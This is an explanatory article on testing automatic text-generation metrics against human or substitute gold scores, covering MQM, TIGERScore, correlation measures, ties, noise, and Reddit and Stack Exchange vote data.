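# Reference judgements for testing text-generation metrics when no official human ratings exist

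## Why metrics need gold scores, and which tasks lack them

An automatic metric scores the quality of text produced by a computer system, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Researchers rely on metrics because human rating is slow and expensive, and a team that changes its system every week cannot ask people to read thousands of outputs each time. But a metric can be wrong, so researchers test it by running it on texts that people have already rated and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. This test is called meta-evaluation, and the human ratings are the gold scores, which researchers treat as correct.

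Researchers can download system outputs with human ratings for translation and summarisation. Such ratings often do not exist for long answers to questions, solutions to maths word problems and replies to open-ended instructions, so researchers build substitute gold scores from another source, such as forum votes, a check of the final answer or the preferences of a strong language model. A metric that agrees with the substitute may be good, or it may only have the same faults.

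### Metrics and reference answers

Metrics fall into a few families, and *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) describes most of them with standard examples. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference answer, a known good answer that comes with the task. Embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore compare the numerical vectors that a language model assigns to the words, so a synonym can earn credit. Trained metrics such as COMET learn from human ratings to predict a score. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to score a text or compare two texts.

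A metric is reference-based if it uses the reference answer and reference-free if it uses only the task and the output. Rewarding outputs for resembling a reference answer does not remove the need for a gold score, because a question or a sentence usually has many good answers, and the reference is only one of them and may not be the best. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has annotators rate the human reference alongside the machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments (a segment is roughly a sentence or a short paragraph).

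Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models were strong at ranking whole translation systems, while older reference-based metrics did better at scoring single segments. Researchers could learn this only by comparing the metrics' scores with human ratings of the same translations.

### What official human ratings look like

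The most careful ratings in the field come from expert error annotation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) applied it to translations from the 2020 WMT campaign, using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which despite its name is a procedure for human annotators. Professional translators read each translation in the context of its whole document, highlighted every error, and labelled it with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity of major, minor or neutral. A major error adds 5 penalty points, most minor errors add 1, and minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25. A segment with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases therefore gets 7 points. The segment's final score is the average over its raters, and 0 is the best possible score.

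Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. WMT (2026) uses different weights when it converts a metric's predicted errors into a score out of 100, subtracting 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one.

All this takes a lot of work. Freitag and colleagues covered 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English segments, each in ten translations, with three ratings per translation. Six translators worked on each language pair, each annotating about 7,000 segments for English–German or about 10,000 for Chinese–English. From the results, the team estimated that a smaller project would need 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English to recover nearly the same ranking of systems.

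Official human ratings are often cheaper and simpler than this. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) lists three methods used for ten years of WMT ratings: direct assessment, in which mostly non-expert raters give a score from 0 to 100; MQM, which exists only for a handful of language pairs; and error span annotation, in which experts mark errors and also give an overall score. WMT chose a version of error span annotation for 2026. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) notes that the SummEval dataset rates summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Official human ratings therefore range from a crowd worker's single score to a translator's itemised list of errors.

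### A metric is only as good as its gold score says

In standard meta-evaluation, researchers compute the correlation between metric scores and gold scores, which is near 1 if the two rise and fall together and near 0 if they are unrelated. Eigler and colleagues report correlations from about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries to over 0.9 for trained metrics on translation between widely used languages. Researchers judge metrics by these correlations, but each correlation depends on both the metric and the gold scores, so a low one does not show which is flawed.

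Freitag and colleagues could separate the two because their translations already had ratings from the original campaign, in which crowd workers rated the Chinese–English translations and a mix of researchers and translators rated the English–German ones. The old and new gold scores disagreed badly. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers put a professional human translation last of the nine they rated, while the expert annotators placed it second of ten, behind only another human translation. The team tested the metrics submitted to WMT against both sets of ratings and found that the ranking of metrics "changes completely".

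Most metrics agreed better with the expert gold than with the original ratings. For English–German, their average system-level Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares how many pairs two scorings order the same way with how many they order oppositely, was 0.64 under the expert gold and 0.44 under the original ratings. Adding human translations to the set lowered the average to 0.12 under the expert gold but only to 0.39 under the original ratings. The experts rated the human translations far above the machine ones, and the metrics did not. A researcher with only the original ratings would have concluded that metrics handle human translations almost as well as machine output. These averages come from few systems, with only seven machine systems for English–German, so the exact values deserve less trust than the size of the drop.

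Other properties of the raters matter besides their expertise. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), a study of 32 metrics for text in a personal style, found that a metric's measured performance in different languages depended on how unevenly the human labels were spread over the scale and how much the raters agreed.

### Why so many outputs have no ratings

A human rating applies only to the output that was rated, because another system's answer to the same question may be better or worse. New systems' outputs therefore start with no ratings, even if people rated the older outputs carefully. This is less of a problem in translation, because WMT collects outputs from current systems each year and organises the rating of them, but most tasks have no institution that does this.

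Some collections of rated outputs exist elsewhere. Eigler and colleagues mention MOCHA, with 40,000 judgements of answers to reading-comprehension questions, and RoSE, with 22,000 annotations of summaries. Both are in English only. Such collections also become outdated, because a metric that correctly orders the mistakes of older systems may fail on the more fluent mistakes of newer ones. The only way to find out is to rate new outputs, and MQM-style expert annotation is "inherently inefficient and costly" (*XQ-MEval*, 2026).

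The lack of gold scores most affects long-form answers, maths solutions and replies to instructions. Datasets for these tasks typically supply questions or instructions and a reference answer for each. Researchers then generate new outputs with the models they choose, so those outputs have no existing human ratings.

### TIGERScore and its seven gold scores

*TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) shows what researchers do in this position. The team set out to build one reference-free metric for any text-generation task. They trained two sizes of Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, on about 42,000 examples of error analysis written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

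TIGERScore takes an instruction, the input and the output under test, and returns a list of errors. Each entry gives the location of the error, the aspect of quality it affects, an explanation with a suggested correction, and a penalty between −5 and −0.5. The score of the output is the sum of the penalties:

score = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ

where m is the number of errors and sᵢ is the penalty for error i. An output with no errors scores 0, and there is no fixed lower limit.

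In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a model was asked when the song "Stayin' Alive" came out. It answered that the Bee Gees released it as a single on 16 December 1577, and added a remark about another song with a similar tempo. TIGERScore marked the wrong year as a major error with a penalty of 4 and the irrelevant remark as a minor error with a penalty of 2, for a total of −6.

TIGERScore's design borrows from MQM, in which researchers add up penalties for separate errors, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) describes. In MQM, people find the errors and the penalties come from a fixed table, while in TIGERScore the model does both. Jiang and colleagues concede that when penalties are summed, a long output can collect many small ones while a short and entirely wrong output gets only one.

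Testing the metric on seven tasks required gold scores for all seven. For four tasks, the test used outputs that other groups had released with ratings. Outputs for the other three were generated for the test, so their gold scores had to come from elsewhere.

| Task | Test data | Inputs | Systems | Source of the gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | SummEval | 100 | 16 | Official human ratings |
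| Translation | WMT-22, Chinese–English | 1,875 | 18 | Official human ratings (MQM) |
| Data-to-text (sentences from structured records) | WebNLG-2020 | 179 | 18 | Official human ratings |
| Story generation | OpenMEVA | 200 | 5 | Official human ratings |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | 1,319 | 2 | Accuracy label: 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if not |
| Instruction following | LIMA, AlpacaEval | 500 | 9 | Ratings from the community of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data |
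| Long-form question answering | ASQA, FeTaQA, CosmosQA, ELI5 | 400 | 4 | Win counts from GPT-4's pairwise comparisons |

(The data-to-text row contains a slip. Eighteen systems on 179 inputs would give 3,222 outputs, but Jiang and colleagues list 2,848, which is exactly 16 systems on 178 inputs.)

In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues describe the results on all seven datasets as correlation with "human ratings", but this is accurate for at most five. Nobody rated the maths solutions, whose gold score records only whether the answer was right. For long-form answers, GPT-4 compared the outputs in pairs, and an answer's gold score was the number of comparisons it won. The body of the paper mentions the GPT-4 scores and an appendix explains every source, but someone who reads only the abstract will believe that people rated the outputs in all seven datasets.

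In the main comparison, which uses Kendall's tau multiplied by 100, the larger TIGERScore model agreed with the gold scores more closely than GPT-4 did on all four tasks with official human ratings, averaging 34.9 to GPT-4's 30.7. GPT-4 did better on all three tasks with stand-in gold scores, averaging 44.0 to TIGERScore's 32.2. Its lead in the overall average, 36.4 to 33.7, therefore comes entirely from tasks without official ratings. The stand-ins may have favoured GPT-4, which was itself the source of the gold scores for long-form answers. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and GPT-4 was much better at school mathematics than any Llama-2 model, so part of its lead is probably genuine.

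Jiang and colleagues had human experts rate 50 of TIGERScore's error analyses for each of the seven tasks. The experts gave 70.8% of them an overall rating of 3 or more out of 5. These ratings cannot replace gold scores for the outputs, because the experts were judging TIGERScore's explanations.

### How common human ratings are now

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues measured how researchers' evaluation of natural language generation (NLG) changed between 2020 and 2025. They collected 14,171 papers from four conferences in that period, used several language models to extract how each paper evaluated its outputs, and analysed 3,334 papers on the 30 most common generation tasks. Human readers checked the extraction on 110 papers. They agreed with it in 95% of cases on whether a paper used a judge model and in 90% on whether it ran a human evaluation.

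Fewer than 1% of the papers used a judge model before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Over the same period, about 95% of papers used automatic metrics throughout, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Judge models do not appear to explain that decline. Yang and colleagues found that papers with a judge model were 1.28 times as likely to include a human evaluation as papers without one, after allowing for year, task and conference. Task made a larger difference, with papers on question answering about half as likely as other papers to include human evaluation.

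Checks of judge models against human judgements have not kept up with their use. Of the 679 papers that used a judge model, 254 (37%) compared it with human judgements. In the papers whose comparisons the team read by hand, judge models agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was near or below 0.4. A researcher who takes a judge model's preferences as gold usually has no evidence that they match human judgement on the outputs in question.

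The figures leave out two of TIGERScore's three problem tasks. Yang and colleagues excluded mathematical reasoning because researchers score it by whether the answer is correct, and instruction following because they saw it as a measure of task success more than of text quality. They counted the papers on these tasks separately. Of 154 papers on mathematical reasoning, 73% reported accuracy. Of 131 on instruction following, 41% reported accuracy and 28% reported a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. Researchers in these areas already had such numbers when they came to test a metric.

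The main sources of stand-in gold are:

- votes that users of question-and-answer forums gave to answers
- ratings that volunteers gave to model outputs
- accuracy labels
- win counts from a strong model's pairwise comparisons
- texts that researchers damaged on purpose, so that they know the order of quality in advance

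## How a gold score becomes a verdict on a metric

Researchers test a metric by computing how closely its scores agree with the gold scores, whatever their source. A different metric can come out best depending on how researchers measure agreement and which outputs they compare with each other, even when the scores are the same. Random errors in the gold scores and a few very weak systems in the test also change the result.

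### Measures of agreement

Suppose that n outputs have gold scores g₁ … gₙ and metric scores m₁ … mₙ, with averages ḡ and m̄. Pearson's correlation measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line:

r = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[ Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² ]

Pearson's correlation depends on the size of the differences between scores, so a single output with an extreme score can change it a lot. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with tied outputs sharing their average rank. The worst output then counts the same whether it is slightly or much worse than the next one.

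Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy both work on pairs of outputs. A pair is concordant if the gold and the metric put the same output ahead, and discordant if they put different outputs ahead. Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ the number of pairs tied only in the gold, T₂ the number tied only in the metric, and T₁₂ the number tied in both. Tau-b, a common version of Kendall's tau, is

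tau-b = (C − D) / √[ (C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂) ]

and pairwise accuracy is the share of all pairs that the metric gets right, including ties:

pairwise accuracy = (C + T₁₂) / (C + D + T₁ + T₂ + T₁₂)

Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a metric that orders 90% of pairs correctly has a tau of 0.8.

The choice of correlation coefficient can reverse the ranking of two metrics. In the instruction-following results of Jiang and colleagues, BLEU scores much higher than UniEval, a trained metric, under Kendall's tau (0.36 to 0.12) but slightly lower under Pearson's correlation (0.29 to 0.31). *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) examined 12 measures, which differ in their coefficient and in how they group the outputs, on six datasets and 32 metrics, and found that the choice of measure affects the results.

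### Ties

Gold scores often tie because human rating scales are coarse and many outputs have no marked errors. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that up to 53% of pairs were tied in the translation ratings it studied. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) reports that 56% of pairs tied on English tasks when three people rated answers from 1 to 3. Accuracy labels have only two values, so they tie very often, and these ties keep tau-b below 1 for a metric with finer scores.

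Metrics differ in how often they give different texts the same score. Jiang and colleagues report that the larger TIGERScore model gave 94.5% of the reference answers in the long-form question test a score of 0, meaning it found no errors. A metric based on numerical vectors, such as BERTScore, rarely produces such ties.

A small example shows how much the treatment of ties matters. Five answers have gold scores 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric A scores them 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it swaps the two best answers and gets the other nine pairs right. Metric B scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It orders all seven untied pairs correctly but gives different scores to the three tied answers.

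| | Pairs right | Pairwise accuracy | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Metric B | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 7/√70 ≈ 0.84 |

Pairwise accuracy favours A and tau-b favours B, because tau-b gives no credit for a correctly predicted tie. Deutsch and colleagues regard this as a weakness, and it is one when a metric's users take every difference in score seriously. But tau-b suits someone who only wants to pick the best answer, because A's swapped pair matters more to them than B's needless distinctions among the lowest-ranked answers.

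Ties can also leave a correlation undefined. If a metric gives every answer to a question the same score, the formula for tau-b becomes zero divided by zero. If researchers leave such questions out of the average, they reward a metric for tying all the answers to a question it would otherwise rank poorly. Deutsch and colleagues warn that existing versions of tau can be gamed.

An alternative is pairwise accuracy with tie calibration. For each metric, the researcher chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy and treats any two scores closer than that as tied. This allows a metric with continuous scores to be credited for predicting ties correctly. Doostmohammadi and colleagues used one threshold per metric across all their tasks, because if nearly all the human ratings in a task tied, a separate threshold for that task could turn every pair into a tie.

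Calibrated accuracies can look high even for a useless metric, because one that gives every output the same score is right about every tied pair. Its accuracy equals the share of tied pairs in the gold, which is about 0.56 for the English tasks in that experiment. GPT-4 reached 0.81 with a reference answer in its prompt but only 0.62 without one, which is not much better than that baseline.

The same is true of BLEU in translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) re-examined metrics from the 2024 WMT campaign, including one deliberately limited to the source sentence, which therefore gave every translation of that sentence the same score. Its pairwise accuracy for English–German was 0.429, all of it from ties, compared with 0.431 for BLEU and 0.542 for the best metric.

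### Pooling outputs or comparing them within each input

Most test sets contain several outputs for each of many inputs. A researcher can pool all the outputs and compute one correlation, or compute a correlation within each input and average the results. For win counts the difference is large. Take two questions with three answers each, in which every answer meets the other two answers to its question once:

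| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Win counts | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Metric scores | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 1 |

Within each question the metric orders the answers exactly as the win counts do, so tau is 1 for both. Pooling gives 15 pairs. The six pairs within a question are all concordant. Of the nine pairs that cross questions, three are concordant, three are discordant and three are tied in the gold. This makes C = 9, D = 3 and T₁ = 3, so

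tau-b = (9 − 3) / √(15 × 12) = 6 / √180 ≈ 0.45

Pooled Pearson's correlation is lower still, at 0.26. But these results are not evidence that the metric made a mistake, because all three answers to question 1 may be better than all three answers to question 2. The win counts can't reflect such a difference, since each answer competed only against answers to its own question, so every question produces the same counts.

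If every question has the same set of win counts, pooling penalises a metric more when its average score varies more from question to question. This variation increases the spread of the metric's scores without adding any agreement with the gold. Two metrics can therefore order the answers to each question equally well and still get different pooled results.

Where gold scores are comparable across inputs, pooling them can instead make a metric look better than it is. The metric that used only the source sentence could not distinguish between translations of the same sentence, so its correlation within sentences was 0. Its pooled Pearson correlation was 0.262, which ranked it 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of BLEU and BERTScore. Dilanni and Deutsch attribute this to comparisons between different sentences. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and a metric can agree with the gold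 scores by predicting that difficulty.

The better method depends on how the metric will be used. To choose the best of several answers to one question, a metric only has to order those answers, so researchers should test it within questions. To pick out the worst outputs from a stream of unrelated requests, it needs scores that are comparable across inputs. Pooled correlation is the relevant test for that use, but win counts cannot provide the gold scores for it.

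Correlations within an input are limited in practice because they rest on very few outputs. With three answers and no ties, tau can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1. With Pearson's correlation, if all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that translation's score becomes an extreme outlier and determines the result.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose a compromise called Pairwise Difference Pearson. They take every pair of translations of the same sentence, compute the difference in gold scores and in metric scores, and then calculate one Pearson correlation over the differences from all sentences. It gives the correct value of 1 for the two questions above, and 0 for the metric that used only the source sentence.

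Their method is also a response to pairwise accuracy, which one of the two researchers helped invent. Pairwise accuracy counts a tiny difference in quality as much as a huge one. To test the effect of this, they built an artificial metric for each category of translation error, which scored translations using only the errors that human annotators had marked in that category. The metrics for frequent errors tended to do best under pairwise accuracy, while those for heavily penalised errors tended to do best under the new measure. A metric that used only the translation, and so could not directly detect mistranslations, fell from 6th place to 16th under the new measure.

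The new measure is sensitive to outliers. In a test that added random noise to a copy of the human scores and treated the result as a metric, the new measure and pooled Pearson held up best, but a single extreme score damaged both more than it damaged pairwise accuracy. Stand-in gold scores with a few extreme values, such as raw vote counts, would need clipping first.

Jiang and colleagues do not state how they grouped the outputs for TIGERScore, either in the paper or on the front page of their code repository. Their maths results show that they did not calculate correlations within each problem and then average them. Each problem had two solutions, and with only two untied points, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are either all 1 or all −1. Their averages over problems would therefore be identical, but Jiang and colleagues report 0.244, 0.233 and 0.216 for the larger model.

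The published results do not show whether the team pooled outputs for the other six tasks. This matters most for long-form answers, where the gold scores are win counts. If the team pooled those outputs, the correlations in that column understate how well the metrics rank answers to the same question, by amounts that vary between metrics.

### Random noise in the gold

Two people asked to rate the same answer may disagree, and so may the same person on two different days. Reliability measures how far a gold score would repeat if researchers collected it again. Its effect on a correlation follows from a simple model in which each observed gold score g is the sum of a stable part t and random noise e:

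g = t + e

Here t is the average that would emerge from endless repetition, and e is unrelated both to t and to the metric's scores m. Because the noise is unrelated to the metric, the covariance of m with g (the average product of their deviations from their means) equals its covariance with t. But the noise does widen the spread of the gold scores, and that spread is in the denominator of Pearson's correlation. Reliability is the share of the gold's variance that comes from the stable part, var(t) / var(g). So

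observed correlation = cov(m, t) / [sd(m) × sd(g)] = true correlation × sd(t) / sd(g) = true correlation × √reliability

If the gold scores have a reliability of 0.49, measured correlations shrink to 0.7 times their true values, because 0.7 is the square root of 0.49. Even a perfect metric would reach only 0.70. Two metrics with true correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 would have measured correlations of 0.42 and 0.35. The better metric still comes out ahead on average, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, and researchers need roughly twice as many outputs to distinguish it from chance.

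Averaging several ratings makes the gold more reliable. If one rating has a reliability of 0.49, the average of three independent ratings has a reliability of 0.74, and the two metrics' observed correlations with the gold become 0.52 and 0.43. To estimate reliability, researchers can collect the gold twice and correlate the two sets, since under this model that correlation equals the reliability. Agreement between raters also indicates reliability. The three raters in the experiment by Doostmohammadi and colleagues agreed with each other at an average Kendall's tau of 0.74, and the majority vote used as the gold was probably more reliable than any single rater.

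The formula also helps explain why automatic translation metrics sometimes agree with the human gold better than a second round of human annotation does. If the annotation is noisy, this can happen even when the measure of agreement is sound. With a reliability of 0.49, two rounds of annotation correlate at 0.49, while a metric with a true correlation of 0.80 correlates with the gold at 0.56. Dilanni and Deutsch instead attribute the problem to the measure of agreement. For English–German translations from 2023, two further rounds of annotation ranked 1st and 2nd among the metrics under their own measure, but 5th and 8th under pairwise accuracy.

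All this depends on the noise being random. The formula is exact only for Pearson's correlation, although noise usually weakens rank correlations too. The formula also describes agreement with t, which includes every mistake that the raters make consistently. If forum users always prefer confident answers to correct ones, more votes will make the gold more reliable without making it more valid. If the gold and the metric share errors, the noise is related to the metric, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one.

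Noise in the gold lowers the correlations of all metrics tested on it by the same factor, so comparing metrics within a task needs less care than comparing results between tasks. A metric with a correlation of 0.42 on one task and 0.50 on another may be equally good at both if the gold for the first is noisier.

### Weak systems and inflated rank correlations

Some pairs of outputs are so easy to order that any sensible metric gets them right. Suppose a question has four answers, one of them gibberish. A metric that ranks the gibberish last and orders the other three at random gets the three pairs containing gibberish right and, on average, half of the other three pairs. Its expected tau is 0.5, even though it is useless for choosing between the three serious answers.

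Information retrieval provides clear evidence that this happens in practice. Researchers in that field test search systems by judging whether the passages the systems return are relevant. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the organisers compared human relevance judgements with those from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to judge relevance. They ranked 75 systems by each set of judgements and found a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings. They concluded that the automatic judgements could replace the human ones.

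Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated tau after removing the systems that humans had ranked lowest. Tau was still about 0.85 without the bottom 15, and the two rankings disagreed on 8% of pairs. It fell to 0.51 among the top 20, where they disagreed on 24% of pairs, and was 0.56 among the top 15.

The strong overall result hid the weak one for the top 20 systems because only 190 of the 2,775 pairs among the 75 systems are pairs of top-20 systems. Those 190 pairs are 7% of the total but, if no scores tied, produced about 30% of the disagreements. They also matter most to a researcher who wants to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

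As Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, humans had judged only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement behind the fall to 0.51 may be noise. Noise also lowers reliability more among systems of similar quality, because the stable differences between them are small while the random errors stay the same size. The fall therefore does not prove that the language model was wrong about the best systems, but a researcher comparing two strong systems still cannot rely on the 0.89.

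Removing weak systems does not always lower the correlation. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Walden and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes the questions and answers used to check whether a long report covers the important facts. System rankings based on its questions had a tau of 0.73 with rankings based on human-written ones, and they report nearly the same correlations on a subset of high-priority systems. Researchers can easily recompute the correlation without the weak systems for any set of gold scores, and one that stays high deserves more trust.

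Averaging scores by system can hide disagreement too, because errors on individual outputs partly cancel. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mehri and Eskenazi on conversational systems, in which measures that ranked the systems perfectly had correlations as low as 0.12 with human judgements of individual responses. A gold score good enough to rank systems may therefore be far too poor to test whether a metric can score single answers.

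### TIGERScore's results by type of gold

These effects are all relevant to the reversal in TIGERScore's results, where GPT-4 trails on tasks with official human ratings and leads on tasks with stand-in gold scores. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' Kendall's tau values, multiplied by 100, with averages calculated separately for each group of tasks.

| Task | TIGERScore-13B | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
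|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 31.3 | 29.3 | −2.0 |
| Translation | 36.5 | 35.4 | −1.1 |
| Data-to-text | 36.4 | 32.3 | −4.2 |
| Story generation | 35.3 | 25.7 | −9.6 |
| Average, official human ratings | 34.9 | 30.7 | −4.2 |
| Long-form question answering | 33.2 | 35.9 | +2.7 |
| Maths word problems | 21.6 | 46.6 | +25.0 |
| Instruction following | 41.8 | 49.5 | +7.7 |
| Average, stand-in gold | 32.2 | 44.0 | +11.8 |

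The reversal also holds under Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, with GPT-4 trailing on the first group and leading on the second.

GPT-4 led the second group by the smallest margin on long-form answers, where its lead should have been largest if it came from having its own comparisons in the gold. About 70% of its total lead on the three tasks comes from maths, where its preferences played no part in the gold. A metric has an advantage in maths if it can solve the problem or is given the solution. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, scored 58.6 on maths with the correct solution in its prompt, well above GPT-4 without it.

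Metrics with no connection to GPT-4 also rank differently in the two groups of tasks. COMET-22, a trained translation metric, averages 29.7 on the tasks with official ratings and 18.8 on the others, while BLEU rises from 11.4 to 20.3. GPT-4's preferences cannot explain much of this change, since BLEU does best on instruction following, where the gold came from community ratings. The tasks differ in the skills they require, the number of systems, the spread of quality among the outputs and probably the reliability of the gold, and any of these could change how the metrics rank.

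To isolate the effect of the gold scores, researchers have to change only those scores and keep the outputs fixed, as Freitag and colleagues did when they had experts re-rate existing translations. For TIGERScore, researchers would have people rate the same long-form answers that GPT-4 compared, then test every metric against both sets of scores.

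## Votes from question-and-answer forums

On forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, users post questions, others write long answers, and readers vote the answers up or down. Researchers can download the answers with their vote counts and get millions of human comparisons at very little cost. However, the voters were not trying to measure quality for an experiment. They also did not judge independently, because earlier votes determined the order in which they saw the answers and the scores shown with them.

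### From votes to preference pairs

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) is a widely used collection of Reddit votes from 2022. According to its data card on Hugging Face, a comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, and busier forums produce higher scores. An answer with 30 points on a quiet forum may therefore be better than one with 300 points on a busy one, so researchers compare only answers to the same question. They collect all the answers, take them two at a time, and record which has the higher score. Each resulting preference pair consists of a question, a preferred answer and a less preferred one.

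Early answers have an advantage in these comparisons because more readers see them. SHP corrects for this by counting an answer as preferred only if its author posted it later than the other answer and it still has the higher score. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, apply the same rule to their own Reddit data. For answers i and j with posting times t and scores u, answer i is preferred to answer j if

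tᵢ > tⱼ and uᵢ > uⱼ

Suppose a question has four answers:

| Answer | Time after the question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 40 |
| B | 1 hour | 15 |
| C | 3 hours | 90 |
| D | 9 hours | 12 |

The four answers form six pairs, but only two satisfy the rule: C beats A, and C beats B. The other four are excluded because the earlier answer won and may have done so because of its head start. This leaves no pairs containing answer D, whose low score could mean either that it is poor or that few people were still reading.

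(The selection rules on the SHP card contain a slip. They require the preferred comment to be "no later than" the other, which is the opposite of the intended rule. Anyone who followed the list as written would keep exactly the pairs that the rule should exclude.)

SHP contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) notes that the subjects range from cooking to legal advice and that people wrote all the answers. SHP's successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds pairs from Stack Exchange.

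Kumar and colleagues added filters to remove doubtful pairs. They required the preferred answer to have at least twice the other's upvotes, and dropped pairs in which one answer had more than five times as many sentences as the other. They also removed edited comments, and took at most five pairs from any thread so that popular threads would not dominate. This left more than a million pairs from 187 subreddits.

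Some researchers apply looser rules to Stack Exchange data. *WorldPM* (2025) treats any two replies with different scores as a preference pair, and counts the questioner's acceptance of a reply as one extra upvote. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also uses upvotes without considering posting time.

To test a metric on such pairs, a researcher scores both answers and counts how often the preferred one gets the higher score. Random scores would get about half the pairs right. Because the pairs never contain a tie, they avoid the problems that ties cause in human ratings, but they also can't be used to test whether a metric gives equally good answers equal scores.

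A side effect of the time rule is that the preferred answer in every pair is the later one. A metric could therefore gain accuracy by favouring text that shows an answer came later, such as "as others have said", whatever the answer's quality. The rule also excludes every case in which the first reply was the best.

### Position and early votes

The time rule corrects for how long an answer has been visible but not for where it appears on the page. In August 2009, Stack Exchange stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment to separate the effect of an answer's position from that of its age. The study reconstructed the order of answers just before each of about 200,000 votes cast before the change and 2.8 million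 cast after it on Stack Overflow, the programming forum. Voters favoured answers nearer the top, and a visible lead in score made this bias stronger.

A late answer that gets a few quick votes can rise up the page, attract more readers and collect more votes. If it overtakes earlier answers, SHP would record a preference for it, even if the quick votes were luck.

In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published a randomised experiment on how much early votes matter. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. They chose at random which comments got a false vote, so any later difference between the groups came from the vote, not the comments.

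A fake positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. This herding effect came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting, and its strength depended on the topic. Fake negative votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a rating's final value depends on its starting value.

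An average boost of 25% could easily reverse the order of two answers with scores of 11 and 10, but it would not usually give one answer twice the score of an equally good one. This is a good reason to require a large ratio between the scores, as Kumar and colleagues do. The requirement only partly solves the problem, because some comments must have gained far more than the average, and the experiment used comments on news stories, not answers to questions.

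Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes for five months, their program found the newest post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. They concluded that sites need protection against people who use votes to steer what others read.

### How well votes match independent preferences

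These experiments show that votes are biased, but not how much information about preference they still contain. Measuring that requires judgements from people who cannot see the votes. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) collected such judgements with an online game. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, chose the one they preferred, and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The guessing made the game fun, and the researchers used the preferences as reference judgements. The game assigned the pairs, placed the images left or right at random, and hid the Reddit scores until the player had chosen.

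In about a week, 2,660 people gave 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs of images, roughly 50 per pair. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs (±4.6 percentage points), compared with the 50% expected by chance. This rose to nearly 90% when one image came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half. Glenski and colleagues concluded that differences in score within the top quarter of posts were meaningless.

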